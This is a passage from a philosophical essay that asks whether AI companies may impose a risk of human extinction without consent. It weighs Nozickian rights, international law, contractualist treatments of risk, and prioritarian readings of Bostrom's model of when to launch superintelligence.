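Biased hiring software also fails this test, because the women it wrongly rejects bear the risk of error and get nothing in return. Hansson's condition therefore supports the critics' case as much as the safety advocates'.

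### Asking eight billion people

One obvious way to avoid violating people's rights is to get their consent first. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that Sam Altman needs his informed consent to risk his life, just as a doctor would. Informed consent is hard to extend, however, to projects that affect everybody. If each person could refuse, a single refusal would be enough to stop a project, and the technological progress that has made people richer would end. But Hansson thinks it inappropriate to speak of informed consent at all when an arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

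A strict believer in rights might accept the veto. She could point out that someone who refuses to be exposed to a risk of death does not violate anybody's rights, even if others miss out on a cure. But she would also have to let one person stop a vaccine factory, or any other project that puts strangers in slight danger. She could limit the veto to projects that fail Hansson's condition, and then consent would matter only where the exchange of risks is unfair.

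Häggström falls back on democratic consent, arguing that companies should not go ahead without legitimate collective approval, particularly since AI will probably transform work and society even if it kills nobody. Going ahead without it looks to him like "an injustice against all of us". He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but in August 2025 he saw none.

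Two months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that over 133,000 people have signed it and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium early in 2026. Rost also cites researchers who think that building superintelligence without the explicit consent of all humanity is an impermissible imposition. Requiring everyone's consent is a much stricter standard than requiring strong public support. The signatories are about one in 60,000 of the people alive, so their votes would barely affect the result of a world referendum, but any one of them could stop the project if everyone had a veto.

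Public support is easier to obtain than everyone's consent, but it is not a substitute for it. If 60% of voters approve of a gamble, the other 40% have still not agreed to risk their lives. A vote in the United States does not bind people in Mozambique, and young children cannot vote anywhere. Democratic approval would make the decision fairer and partly answer Coxon's complaint that private companies are deciding by themselves, but it would not show that the companies had respected the right of each person they endangered.

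Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Even if most people would, this is a prediction, and the companies have neither asked them nor offered them immortality. A taxi driver who jumps the bridge because he feels sure his passengers would have agreed does not have their permission.

### Nobody left to compensate

Nozick allows people to cross someone's boundary without asking first, and pay compensation afterwards, in some cases where it is impossible to identify the victim in advance or far too expensive to negotiate with everyone who might be the victim. AI companies could argue that asking eight billion people would clearly be too expensive.

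Nozick attaches conditions, however, and one concerns fear. Suppose a man announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You might think $2,000 is fair compensation for a broken arm and still spend the month afraid. Even if he pays his victims in full, nobody compensates the people who were afraid but escaped injury. Nozick concludes that society may prohibit acts that frighten people in this way. Many people do fear what AI might do to them, but this can't be the whole objection, because people who have never heard of superintelligence don't fear it and are in just as much danger.

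It matters more that the person who takes the risk must be able to pay compensation. Nozick observes that if nobody can compensate for an injury, a rule that permits it only with compensation in effect forbids it. Death is already a difficult case. He suggests that a dead person's estate could receive a payment, and that people could sell the right to this payment while alive to benefit from it themselves. But if everyone dies, there will be no estates, no heirs and no company to pay them, so no investor would buy the right to a payment due only then.

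The remaining possibility is to compensate everyone in advance for the risk. Suppose each person would accept a 1% chance of death for $10,000, a very low price by the standards of rich countries. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, more than half of what the world economy produces in a year. Nozick thinks it would be enormously cumbersome to work out and pay compensation for every risk from ordinary activities, so he considers cheaper arrangements such as Fried's exchange. Those arrangements don't work for extinction risk either. His theory therefore gives a strong reason to forbid imposing that risk, even though he usually defends people's freedom to do business as they like.

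The public also wouldn't owe the companies anything for stopping them. Nozick thinks that when a society bans someone from doing something that might be dangerous, such as driving with epilepsy, the people made safer sometimes have to compensate him. But he thinks nobody has to compensate a man for preventing him from playing Russian roulette on them, and residents near a factory don't have to compensate its owner for profits lost because they won't let him use a very risky process.

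### If somebody else would build it anyway

None of this addresses the defence, found in Coxon's account of Anthropic, that a careful company makes everyone safer if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway.

Part of this defence is that one company more or less makes no difference. Thomson imagines two people who each pour some poison into a lake, neither of them enough to kill the fish alone. If they do it at the same time, they jointly kill the fish. If one pours on Monday and the other on Tuesday, Thomson thinks that each of them has killed the fish, because Monday's poison made Tuesday's deadly. A company that contributes one discovery to a dangerous AI is in a similar position, and it can be a cause of the harm even though others helped to cause it.

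Small risks also add up. Häggström notes that if a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's models too. After 35 such releases, if the risks are independent, humanity's chance of having survived is 0.98³⁵, or a little under a half. Nozick discusses a milder version of this problem, in which many people each do something slightly risky and banning every act would be excessive. Deciding which acts are valuable enough to allow would seem to require a central authority, which is missing when companies decide for themselves.

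The more serious part of the defence is that the careful company makes things better. A strict believer in rights can reply that nobody may punish an innocent man, even to stop a mob from rampaging through a town. Nozick calls the view that allows such punishment a "utilitarianism of rights", because it treats violations as something to minimise. A company that endangers everyone so that others will endanger them less seems to make the same mistake.

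The comparison fails in the case that matters most to the company, where the careful company really lowers the total risk. The innocent man suffers for the sake of other people, but here the people endangered are the same people protected, and each of them is more likely to survive. Suppose a reckless company is about to build an AI with a 20% chance of killing everyone. The careful company can first build an AI with a 10% chance of doing so, after which nobody builds the other one. This halves everybody's risk, and it is hard to see who could complain that the company had violated her rights, even though nobody gave permission.

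The facts may be different, though. If both companies go ahead, and the risks are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The careful company has then made everyone less safe than if it had stayed out, and if its success also makes its rivals hurry, the chance is higher still. People who are sure that superintelligence is coming can easily overlook how their own work adds to the danger. The race is not inevitable, since governments could agree to ban the largest training runs. Defenders of the company can reply that many people who deplore nuclear weapons do not want one country to give up its own while its rivals keep theirs.

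Even a company that lowers the risk has only a limited excuse. When the taxi driver is speeding towards the rising bridge, a passenger may grab the wheel without consulting the others. But if she can then brake, she must not make the jump herself, however well she drives. Similarly, a company that could stop the whole race would have no excuse for continuing.

A company might instead admit that it infringes people's rights and say that it does so to avert something far worse. Nozick leaves open whether his constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and human extinction would surely count. But if the threat of extinction can justify a company in overriding eight billion people's right to life, it can more easily justify a government in overriding a few companies' right to use their computers as they please.

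### The argument in law

Lawyers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking what states owe their people. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) start from the human right to life, which they think obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as not to kill them. They combine this right with the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason for states to delay preventive measures against a danger that may be serious and irreversible. They argue that this principle is now a general principle of international law, and that states therefore have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Their argument does not require an estimate of the risk, and they stress that most experts who give warnings do not call a catastrophe highly probable.

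They also describe how little states had done to fulfill this duty. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI do not directly address extinction. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic harms from advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

If Druzin and colleagues are right, governments that do nothing about extinction risk are breaking international law, whether or not a risk by itself violates anybody's rights. But this conclusion depends on the precautionary principle, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what it requires in law. The principle is also hard to apply when delay harms people too, such as those dying of a disease that AI might have cured. The argument concerns the duties of states, and it does not show that companies are already breaking the law or that states must stop them from building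 advanced AI altogether. It also does not give extinction priority over other risks, since a state that has to protect people's lives from a future superintelligence also has to protect them from a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice to black patients.

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has proposed holding individuals responsible for a new international crime, "postericide", meaning intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. The crime would not require any deaths, so people could be tried for it before a catastrophe happened. The law would then treat creating such a danger as a wrong in itself. No treaty has made postericide a crime, and the proposal does not establish that AI developers would be guilty of it. Executives who have publicly warned that AI could kill everyone would find it hard to say that they were unaware of the danger,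 but a prosecutor would still have to prove that they had no good enough reason for taking the risk.

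## Whether the risk can be justified to each person

To prove that an AI company was reckless, a prosecutor would have to show that it had no good enough reason for taking the risk. Contractualists judge whether a reason is good enough by asking whether the company could justify the risk to each person it endangers, one at a time.

### How the test works

In Scanlon's test, we compare a principle that permits the act with the alternatives. We find the person with the strongest objection to each principle, then reject the principle that faces the strongest objection of all. In the case of the driverless train, no passenger who is made late can object as strongly as the man on the track, so the bystander must pull the lever.

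An objection must be one that anybody in the same position would have reason to make, which rules out complaints based on eccentric tastes. But it need not be about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive if no more than a tenth of the population walks on it. Someone who would rather nobody walked on the lawn could still object to the disrespect in a rule that reserves it for a privileged racial minority.

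### Discounting for risk

Most acts only risk harming people, so contractualists have to decide how strongly someone can object to a risk. Frick (2015) defends an ex ante answer in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Frick starts with the objection a person would have if the harm were certain, then discounts it by the chance that the harm will not happen.

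Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of no protection, so about a thousand will die. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The riskier vaccine is then worth 9.99 to each child and the safer one 8. Frick chooses the riskier one, because the doctors could tell every family afterwards that they had done what was best for that child.

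The riskier vaccine looks worse when judged ex post, because at least one child is almost certain to die, and that child can object more strongly than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally judged risks this way, but in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) he accepts that contractualists should sometimes judge them ex ante.

Rüger thinks Frick gives too much importance to whether we know who the victim is. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You have to choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at all the others, where flying glass will lower each hostage's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, so shooting at it gives each an expected loss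 of about 0.38, compared with about 0.48 for shooting at the others. On Frick's view, you should then let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque, and he prefers an amended ex post view.

### When everyone dies together

This disagreement matters much less for extinction. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, imagines a government that can avert a disaster in two ways. With the first, Bob Johnson in Florida will lose his leg. The second releases a gas over California that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians and is otherwise harmless. Ex ante, each Californian can object only to a one-in-40-million chance of death. An ex post contractualist considers the complaint of whoever turns out worst off, but the chance that anyone dies is also only one in 40 million, because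 the Californians all live or all die. If she discounts that complaint by its probability, she too must release the gas and save Bob's leg.

Curran makes the same point about AI catastrophes in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. If a disaster has a 0.005% chance of killing all of 100 million people, the expected number of deaths is 5,000, but no possible outcome involves exactly 5,000 deaths. An ex post contractualist therefore cannot appeal to 5,000 victims and must instead consider 100 million objections, each heavily discounted.

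She could refuse to discount objections for the improbability of harm, but then she would forbid far too much. Curran imagines a flight path over an island with one inhabitant, whom a falling plane might conceivably kill. If his objection counted as an objection to certain death, the route could not be justified by any amount of time it saved passengers. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau proposes counting the victim's full objection only when it is certain that there will be a victim. An AI company's product with a 90% chance of harming nobody would not meet that condition, so her proposal would not help against the company.

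On this view, imposing a risk on more people does not strengthen the objection to it, an implication safety advocates rarely mention. If a company imposes a 10% risk of death on one stranger, she has a strong objection. If it imposes the same risk on eight billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 0.1 to 800 million, but the strongest objection is still one person's objection to a 10% risk. This matters if somebody has a strong objection to waiting, but not if the company only wants to make money sooner, since the lone stranger's objection would have been enough to stop it.

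### A patient who cannot wait

Suppose launching an AI now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone. If it succeeds, it will cure a woman who would otherwise die this year. Waiting would make the AI safe, but it would arrive too late to save her. Launching now raises her chance of survival from zero to 90%, and lowers that of a healthy man who gains nothing from speed from 100% to 90%. Because her gain is nine times his loss, her objection to waiting is much stronger than his objection to launching.

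Every other healthy person can object only to losing the same 10 points. Strict pairwise comparison therefore favours the patient, and would do so even if a trillion people objected. It doesn't count people who would never be born. Someone who added up expected deaths would think it mad to favour the patient, because in expectation the launch saves 0.9 lives and causes 800 million deaths.

Chances of survival are a crude measure, however, because a young man usually loses more by dying than a sick woman gains from a cure. Suppose the cure would give her ten more years. She gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 expected years from the launch, while a man with 60 years left loses 0.1 × 60 = 6, so she still has the stronger objection. If the cure would give her only five years, she gains 4.5 and he has the stronger objection. The two objections are equally strong if the cure would give her six years and eight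 months.

More generally, let p be the risk of extinction, g the years the patient would gain and L the years the healthy person has left. The comparison favours launching when (1 − p)g is greater than pL, which means when p is less than g/(g + L). If the patient would gain ten years and the healthy person has 60 left, the comparison favours launching at any risk below one in seven. If the patient is a child who would gain 80 years, and nobody else has more than 80 years left, it favours launching even at a 49% risk of extinction.

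Finding a million more patients would not strengthen the company's case, since each could speak only for herself. Pointing out that healthy people will one day fall ill and may need a cure too, as Bostrom emphasises, would not help much either, because it would weaken the healthy man's objection, which is already the weaker one in most of these examples.

The result is not specific to AI. Parfit made the same kind of objection to sparing Blue all of her pain when everyone could have been spared some. Some people will take the case of the dying patient as one more reason to reject contractualism, but contractualists can reply in several ways without giving up the theory.

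### Asking for help and being put in danger

The patient wants the company to rescue her, whereas the healthy man wants it not to endanger him. Most people think his demand is stronger. A hospital may give a scarce drug to five patients and let a sixth die, but it may not withhold the drug from the sixth so that it can transplant his organs into the others.

Contractualists can explain this because people can object to a principle for reasons other than well-being. If strangers could gamble with a man's life whenever somebody else needed help, he would have little control over whether he lived or died. He would have reason to object to that as well as to the years he might lose. Scanlon suggests that principles about killing may include the idea that the value of saving others doesn't justify killing.

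To change the result, though, the healthy man's objection to being endangered would have to count more than nine times as much as an objection to not being rescued, if we measure objections by chances of survival. With the ten-year cure, one and a half times would be enough. The factor of nine would rise to 99 if the risk of extinction were 1%, and to nearly a million if it were one in a million.

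Such a large factor is hard to believe, because we do let people endanger others in order to save lives. Frances Kamm gives the example of a city that allows ambulances to speed, knowing that this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people think the city may do this, but a driver may not refuse to brake for a pedestrian in front of him, even if the delay will kill the five patients inside. In *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), James Lenman finds contractualism well placed to explain why people can accept a risk of a harm that nobody may inflict on them directly. But it is hard to say what "directly" means, especially if the agent's intentions make no difference, and neither an ambulance driver nor an AI company intends to kill anyone.

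A better way to set the limit is to consider what the healthy man would himself have to do for the patient. Scanlon thinks it wrong not to prevent something very bad when we can do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. Curran describes Harry, who sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. Harry must cross, despite a very small chance that a car will kill him. If the chance were 10%, most people would think him heroic for crossing and would not blame him for staying put. It would be very strange if he were free to refuse a 10% risk of death for a stranger's sake but a company could impose the same risk on him without asking.

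Steuwer uses a similar idea to defend small risks. If someone would have been morally required to accept a risk to save another person, he cannot complain when a third party imposes it for that purpose. By the reverse reasoning, the healthy man has a good objection to the launch, because he would not have been required to accept its risk. Not all contractualists would agree about how much he may refuse. Elizabeth Ashford argues that contractualism requires us to make even great sacrifices when someone else would otherwise suffer much worse. On her view, he might have to accept the 10% risk, and he would then have little ground for complaint against the company.

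In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) proposes a stricter rule that regulators should permit a beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Under this rule, regulators would have to stop the launch, because the healthy man can expect to be worse off. The patient would reply that stopping it makes her worse off. The rule condemns the launch only if we treat not launching as the baseline, and a contractualist still has to explain to her why her death counts as part of that baseline.

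### A rule for every launch

Scanlon's test applies to general principles, and someone will always be dying. A principle that lets a company risk extinction to save one patient this year would let another company do the same for another patient next year.

If companies make one such launch at the start of every year, the patient with the ten-year cure can expect to gain only about 5.9 years, because a later launch may kill her. The man with 60 years left can expect to live only about nine more, so he loses about 51. His objection is then far stronger than hers, and the principle fails even if being put in danger is given no extra weight.

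The company could answer that it wants to launch only once. If the first superintelligence works, it may make later ones safe or unnecessary. Under a principle that allows only one launch, the original figures apply again. Contractualists have not agreed on how narrow a principle may be.

The company might also appeal to a broader principle. Rahul Kumar discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, gains nothing from air travel and dies when debris falls on him. Jeb does gain from living in a society where people may pursue their own aims, so perhaps he cannot reasonably reject a principle that lets people impose small risks on one another. The company could similarly say that its launch is part of medical progress, from which nearly everyone gains.

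Curran shows what is wrong with this while defending protection against natural disasters. A single project to protect a city from its volcano will probably save nobody, but a long programme of such projects will almost certainly save someone, so an ex post contractualist can justify the programme as a whole. She admits that this lets a useless project share in the justification of the rest. In the same way, an AI launch could share in the justification of vaccines and cancer drugs if it were grouped with them. But medical research would still be a good thing without the launch, so the benefits of that research do not justify the launch.

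A contractualist might instead choose the principle before anybody knows who will fall ill. Each of eight billion people would then have a one-in-eight-billion chance of being the patient and a 10% chance of being killed, so everyone would vote against the launch. But the verdict would then depend on ignorance, as it did with the opaque boxes. Frick's view would favour the patient once she has her diagnosis.

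She could even use part of Frick's theory against anyone who told her that she would have voted no last year. Frick requires each step in carrying out a policy to be justifiable at the time. A scheme that picks people at random for dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects before anyone is picked, but forcing the experiments on those picked would still be wrong. The patient can say that she too is being sacrificed to a bargain that no longer benefits her. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors would be attacking their subjects, while a company that waits only fails to save her.

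### How sure the cure is

The example also assumes that only the AI can save the patient and that it certainly will unless it kills everyone. Companies cannot promise anything like this.

If another treatment would give her an 80% chance of survival, launching raises it by only 10 points, and her objection is no stronger than the healthy man's. If objections are measured in years and the cure gives ten years, a 30% chance of another treatment also makes the two equal. Many contractualists would then let the number of people on each side break the tie. One healthy man's objection cancels hers, and the other healthy people's objections are left unopposed.

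Doubts about whether the AI would cure her weaken her objection in the same way. If nothing else can save her, her objection is weaker than the healthy man's once the chance that a successful AI cures her in time falls below 11%, or below two-thirds if we measure in years. When both doubts apply, her objection can be weaker than his even if each doubt is quite modest. Suppose a successful AI has a 20% chance of finding her cure in time, and doctors have a 30% chance of finding another. If the company waits, she has a 30% chance of survival. If it launches, she has 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or 39.6%. Launching therefore raises her chance of survival by 9.6 percentage points, slightly less than the 10 points he loses.

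These are good reasons to distrust a company that invokes dying patients to justify hurrying. It could also look for cures with narrower AI systems that do not endanger everyone. But waiting may not make the AI perfectly safe, and if it lowers the risk from 10% to 4%, the delay reduces the healthy man's risk by only six percentage points. Tens of millions of people die every year, and to justify the launch the company needs only one who has no other hope and a fair chance of a cure. A contractualist who relies on these doubts alone would have to approve the launch if such a person came forward.

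### Letting some numbers count

Partial aggregation can still condemn the launch even then. On Alex Voorhoeve's account, which Curran adopts, a smaller claim can be added to others if the person who holds it would be allowed to put it ahead of the larger one. The healthy man may refuse a 10% risk of death to save the patient, so his claim counts. There are billions of healthy people, and ten of them losing 10 points each are enough to outweigh the patient's 90.

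This brings back some of the adding across people that contractualists wanted to avoid, but only among claims that are each serious. Steuwer also thinks contractualists can depart from their theory when enough lives are at stake, just as a catastrophe may override strict rights. A risk that amounts to 800 million expected deaths would surely qualify. But anyone who condemns the launch for that reason relies on the kind of sum that safety advocates said they did not need.

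A contractualist who wants to condemn the launch without adding up expected deaths has to give up measuring objections only by what each person can expect to lose. Her best argument is that a company may not impose a risk on someone for a stranger's sake if that person could rightly refuse to take it. This rules out a 10% risk of extinction, and probably a 1% risk too, but not a launch that carries a one-in-a-million risk and would save a dying patient, because Harry would have to cross the road at those odds. Someone who adds up expected deaths would still forbid that launch, since it would save one person at an expected toll of 8,000 deaths.

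## What priority to the worst off implies

Prioritarians add up everyone's gains and losses, giving extra weight to people who are badly off, so they don't have to let one dying patient decide for eight billion people. Many of the worst off are old or sick and will die soon anyway. If AI might cure them, they have less to lose and more to gain than most people from accepting a risk of extinction. This complicates safety advocates' expectation that prioritarianism condemns the risk because an AI that killed everyone would kill the worst off too.

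### What dying costs the badly off

A prioritarian ranks outcomes by the sum f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ), where w₁ is the first person's wellbeing, w₂ is the second person's, and so on. The function f is increasing and concave, like the square root, so each extra unit of a person's wellbeing adds to the sum, but by less than the unit before.

Suppose one person has 4 units of wellbeing ahead of her, another has 64, and each would lose all of it by dying. Taking square roots to give priority to the worse off shrinks these losses to 2 and 8, so the better-off person's death still counts for four times as much. Each of the badly off person's units gets extra weight, but she has fewer units to lose.

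Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, work out what several methods imply about protecting people from death. If death counts as zero, someone who applies f to final outcomes must put more value on lowering the better-off person's risk. For someone who applies f to each person's prospects, the answer depends on f. The square root also favours the better-off person, the logarithm gives equal value to a small reduction in either person's risk, and a function that flattens out even faster than the logarithm favours the worse-off person.

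Many people dislike any method that values some lives above others. Adler and colleagues mention the hostile reaction when the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned a lower value to older people's lives in its air pollution rules. A prioritarian may dislike this too, but unequal values follow from measuring a death by the wellbeing it takes away.

She would still condemn an AI that risked killing both people and offered them nothing in return. But with the square root, four-fifths of her objection would come from what the better-off person could lose, so the deaths of the worst off add less to the advocates' case than one might expect.

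### Surgery instead of roulette

AI companies do offer something in return for the risk they impose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people already alive. Although he is known for giving weight to future generations, he leaves them for later work.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a bypass operation. Without it, she runs a small risk of a fatal heart attack every day, and the risks accumulate. The operation may kill her, but it may also give her many healthy years. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Russell and others have used, because a roulette player would be fine if he put the gun down. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing.

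His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

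This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful AI gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the same calculation would put the limit at one-third, which is still a far higher risk than most safety advocates would tolerate.

In the later models, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose this research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 32%. Another year of research would then lower it by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing a 68% chance of a very long life, so waiting would lose about as much as it gained. If the risk started at 50%, the wait would last nearly nine years.

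Bostrom then changes the assumptions one by one. If people care less about years in the distant future, they should usually wait longer. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should wait less. They should be more cautious if each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. Researchers may learn fastest once they have the finished system, in which case the best strategy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it.

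Medical progress would make the biggest difference to how long it makes sense to wait. Bostrom thinks that if other research were about to slow ageing by 90%, people might sensibly delay superintelligence for 50 years, since most of them would live to see it.

### Why priority may favour hurrying

In these models, a year of life counts the same whoever gets it. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off would make the best launch date earlier, because people who are poor or miserable lose less if the gamble fails and gain more if it succeeds. The old and the sick have a further reason to want an early launch, since they may die before the odds improve.

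Bostrom rejects the objection that poor people have more reason to wait because poor countries have young populations, so poor people may have more years left than rich people. He says that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest, and that the difference in age narrows the gap in average remaining years but does not close it.

To see how much the priority matters, take the people with 4 and 64 units ahead of them. AI would bring both to 100 if it succeeded, but with probability p it would kill them and leave them at 0. Someone who goes by expected value compares 200 × (1 − p) with the 68 units the two have now, and accepts the gamble if p is at most 0.66.

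An ex ante prioritarian works out each person's expected wellbeing and then takes the square root. With the AI, each can expect 100 × (1 − p), and the two square roots add up to 20 × √(1 − p). Without it, they add up to 2 + 8 = 10. She accepts the gamble if p is at most 0.75, which is a higher risk than someone maximizing expected value would accept.

An ex post prioritarian takes the square root of what each person ends up with, adds these up, and then averages over the possible outcomes. Success scores 10 + 10 = 20 and catastrophe scores 0, so the gamble is worth 20 × (1 − p). The alternative is again worth 10, so she accepts the gamble only if p is at most 0.50.

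The reason for the difference is clearer if both people start with 34 units. The limit is still 0.66 under expected value, and also under ex ante prioritarianism, because neither person is worse off than the other. Under ex post prioritarianism it is only 0.42. Both prioritarian limits are higher when the two people start with 4 and 64 units, because the person with 4 gains so much if the AI succeeds. So Bostrom is right that helping the worst off counts in favour of the gamble on either version of prioritarianism.

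But an ex post prioritarian is also cautious about the gamble. In the catastrophe both people end up at zero, as badly off as anyone can be, so she gives their losses great weight. She gives little weight to the last units they gain if all goes well. In this example, her caution outweighs the help for the poorer person. An ex ante prioritarian looks only at the two people's prospects, which are now equally good.

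Bostrom weights people's interests by how well off they would be without AI, which is closer to ex ante prioritarianism. An ex post prioritarian would also consider how badly off the catastrophe would leave them. This strengthens the case for safety, but not by much if the benefits of AI are as large as he supposes. If people would get 40 years of life without AI and 1,400 if it goes well, valuing those years by their square roots under the ex post method lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe only from 97% to 83%.

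### Counting whole lives

The example counts only the wellbeing people have left, but many prioritarians would judge who is badly off by whole lives. Suppose the person with 4 units left is an old man who has already had 60, and the person with 64 left is a newborn. Without AI, both lives will contain 64 units. The ex ante limit falls from 0.75 to 0.62, which is now below the limit that expected value sets, and the ex post limit falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The old man is no longer worse off than the child, and if the AI kills them both, he will already have had 60 of his 64 units, while she will have had none.

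Suppose instead that the person with 4 units left is a sick young woman, and that she and the healthier person have each had 10 units so far. The ex ante limit is then 0.72 and the ex post limit 0.59, so the case for hurrying still holds. For a prioritarian who counts whole lives, that case therefore depends on whether most of the people with little time left are old or have been unlucky.

Bostrom considers two views of lifespan that would favour delay. On one, people are better off the longer they have already lived, so the interests of the young get more weight, and the young have time to wait. He thinks this view is mistaken. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, the 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time so far.

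On the other view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is bad, but living much longer adds little. This would make the best launch date significantly later, because a successful launch would be worth less and the risk would fall mainly on the young, who have not yet had 70 years. Bostrom suspects that people find this view attractive because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

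Bostrom's example of the two patients is convincing, but both of them will die at 30, so it does not show that a child and an 80-year-old have equal claims. He prefers to count the total length of each life, and he estimates that in rich countries people around 80 have the shortest total life expectancy, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. That would again favour hurrying, though total lifespans differ much less than the years people have left. And if the launch fails, the child will have had a far shorter life than the 80-year-old.

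The study of patients shows that old people want to go on living, which is a good reason to reject the "full cup" view, but it does not show that living from age 900 to 1,000 would be worth as much to someone as living from 20 to 30.

### Whether the poor would get the cure

The prioritarian argument for hurrying also assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits. Bostrom says that the country leading the development of AI might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions outside his paper. They matter here because the limits fall sharply if success brings the better-off person to 100 but the worse-off person only from 4 to 10, as the last row of this table shows.

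| Highest acceptable risk of killing both people | Expected value | Ex ante priority | Ex post priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have 4 and 64 units left | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| They have 34 units left each | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| They have 4 and 64 left, and the first has already had 60 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| They have 4 and 64 left, and success brings the first only to 10 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

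The Mozambican farmer could doubt that she would be among the first to get treatment for ageing. If it reached her country 30 years late, she might well be dead. Some people who discussed the paper online pointed out a worse possibility, that a few powerful people might gain control of superintelligence and use it to keep everybody else in inescapable servitude. Bostrom's simple model has only two outcomes, a very long life and death. A prioritarian would give great weight to a third, in which the powerless live long and miserable lives.

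### What people want besides long lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's case for hurrying abhorrent. He points out that Bostrom counts only existing people, and mostly considers their wellbeing rather than what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Overruling her for her own good would be paternalism, and Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

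Häggström argued in 2025 that one need not appeal to future generations when everyone now alive is in danger. Bostrom also leaves future generations out, but finds that people now alive may do best by accepting the danger. Häggström can answer that people now alive also care about what happens after they die. Online readers made the same point, saying that most people want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. Bostrom's planner works out how many years a patient can expect, whereas a surgeon would ask her what she wanted.

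Bostrom considers how much people care about each other. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue, but that wish would have to be very strong to change his simplest result. If each person minded the end of humanity as much as losing another 1,400 years of her own life, launching would still be worthwhile at any risk below about 49%. For that limit to fall to 1%, she would have to mind it as much as losing about 135,000 years.

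It is hard to believe that these numbers describe what anyone wants, which is a problem for the model as much as for its critics. Few people who refuse a 10% risk of extinction have calculated how many centuries of life they would give up by refusing. They may value the fifth century of their lives far less than the next ten years.

Readers online also complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely doctors are to slow ageing without superintelligence, although he agrees that slowing it would justify a much longer wait. He replied that better medicine would be a good way to make waiting less harmful, but that progress had been slow.

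In his conclusions, Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving AI development into secret military projects. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom present a reckless conclusion without defending it. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that he does not hold this view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

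That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and the result is awkward for safety advocates whatever Bostrom himself believes. Someone who cares only about existing people and gives priority to the worst off cannot reject a launch just because it might kill them. She also has to show that they would gain too little from it or could get the same benefits more safely by waiting.

### Equality after everyone is dead

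One online reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk in his model represent the share of humanity that can expect to die. On that reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought that almost anyone would find the certain killing horrible, and that the gamble is worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that killing people by lottery would leave the survivors vastly better off than the victims, an inequality to which some egalitarians would object.

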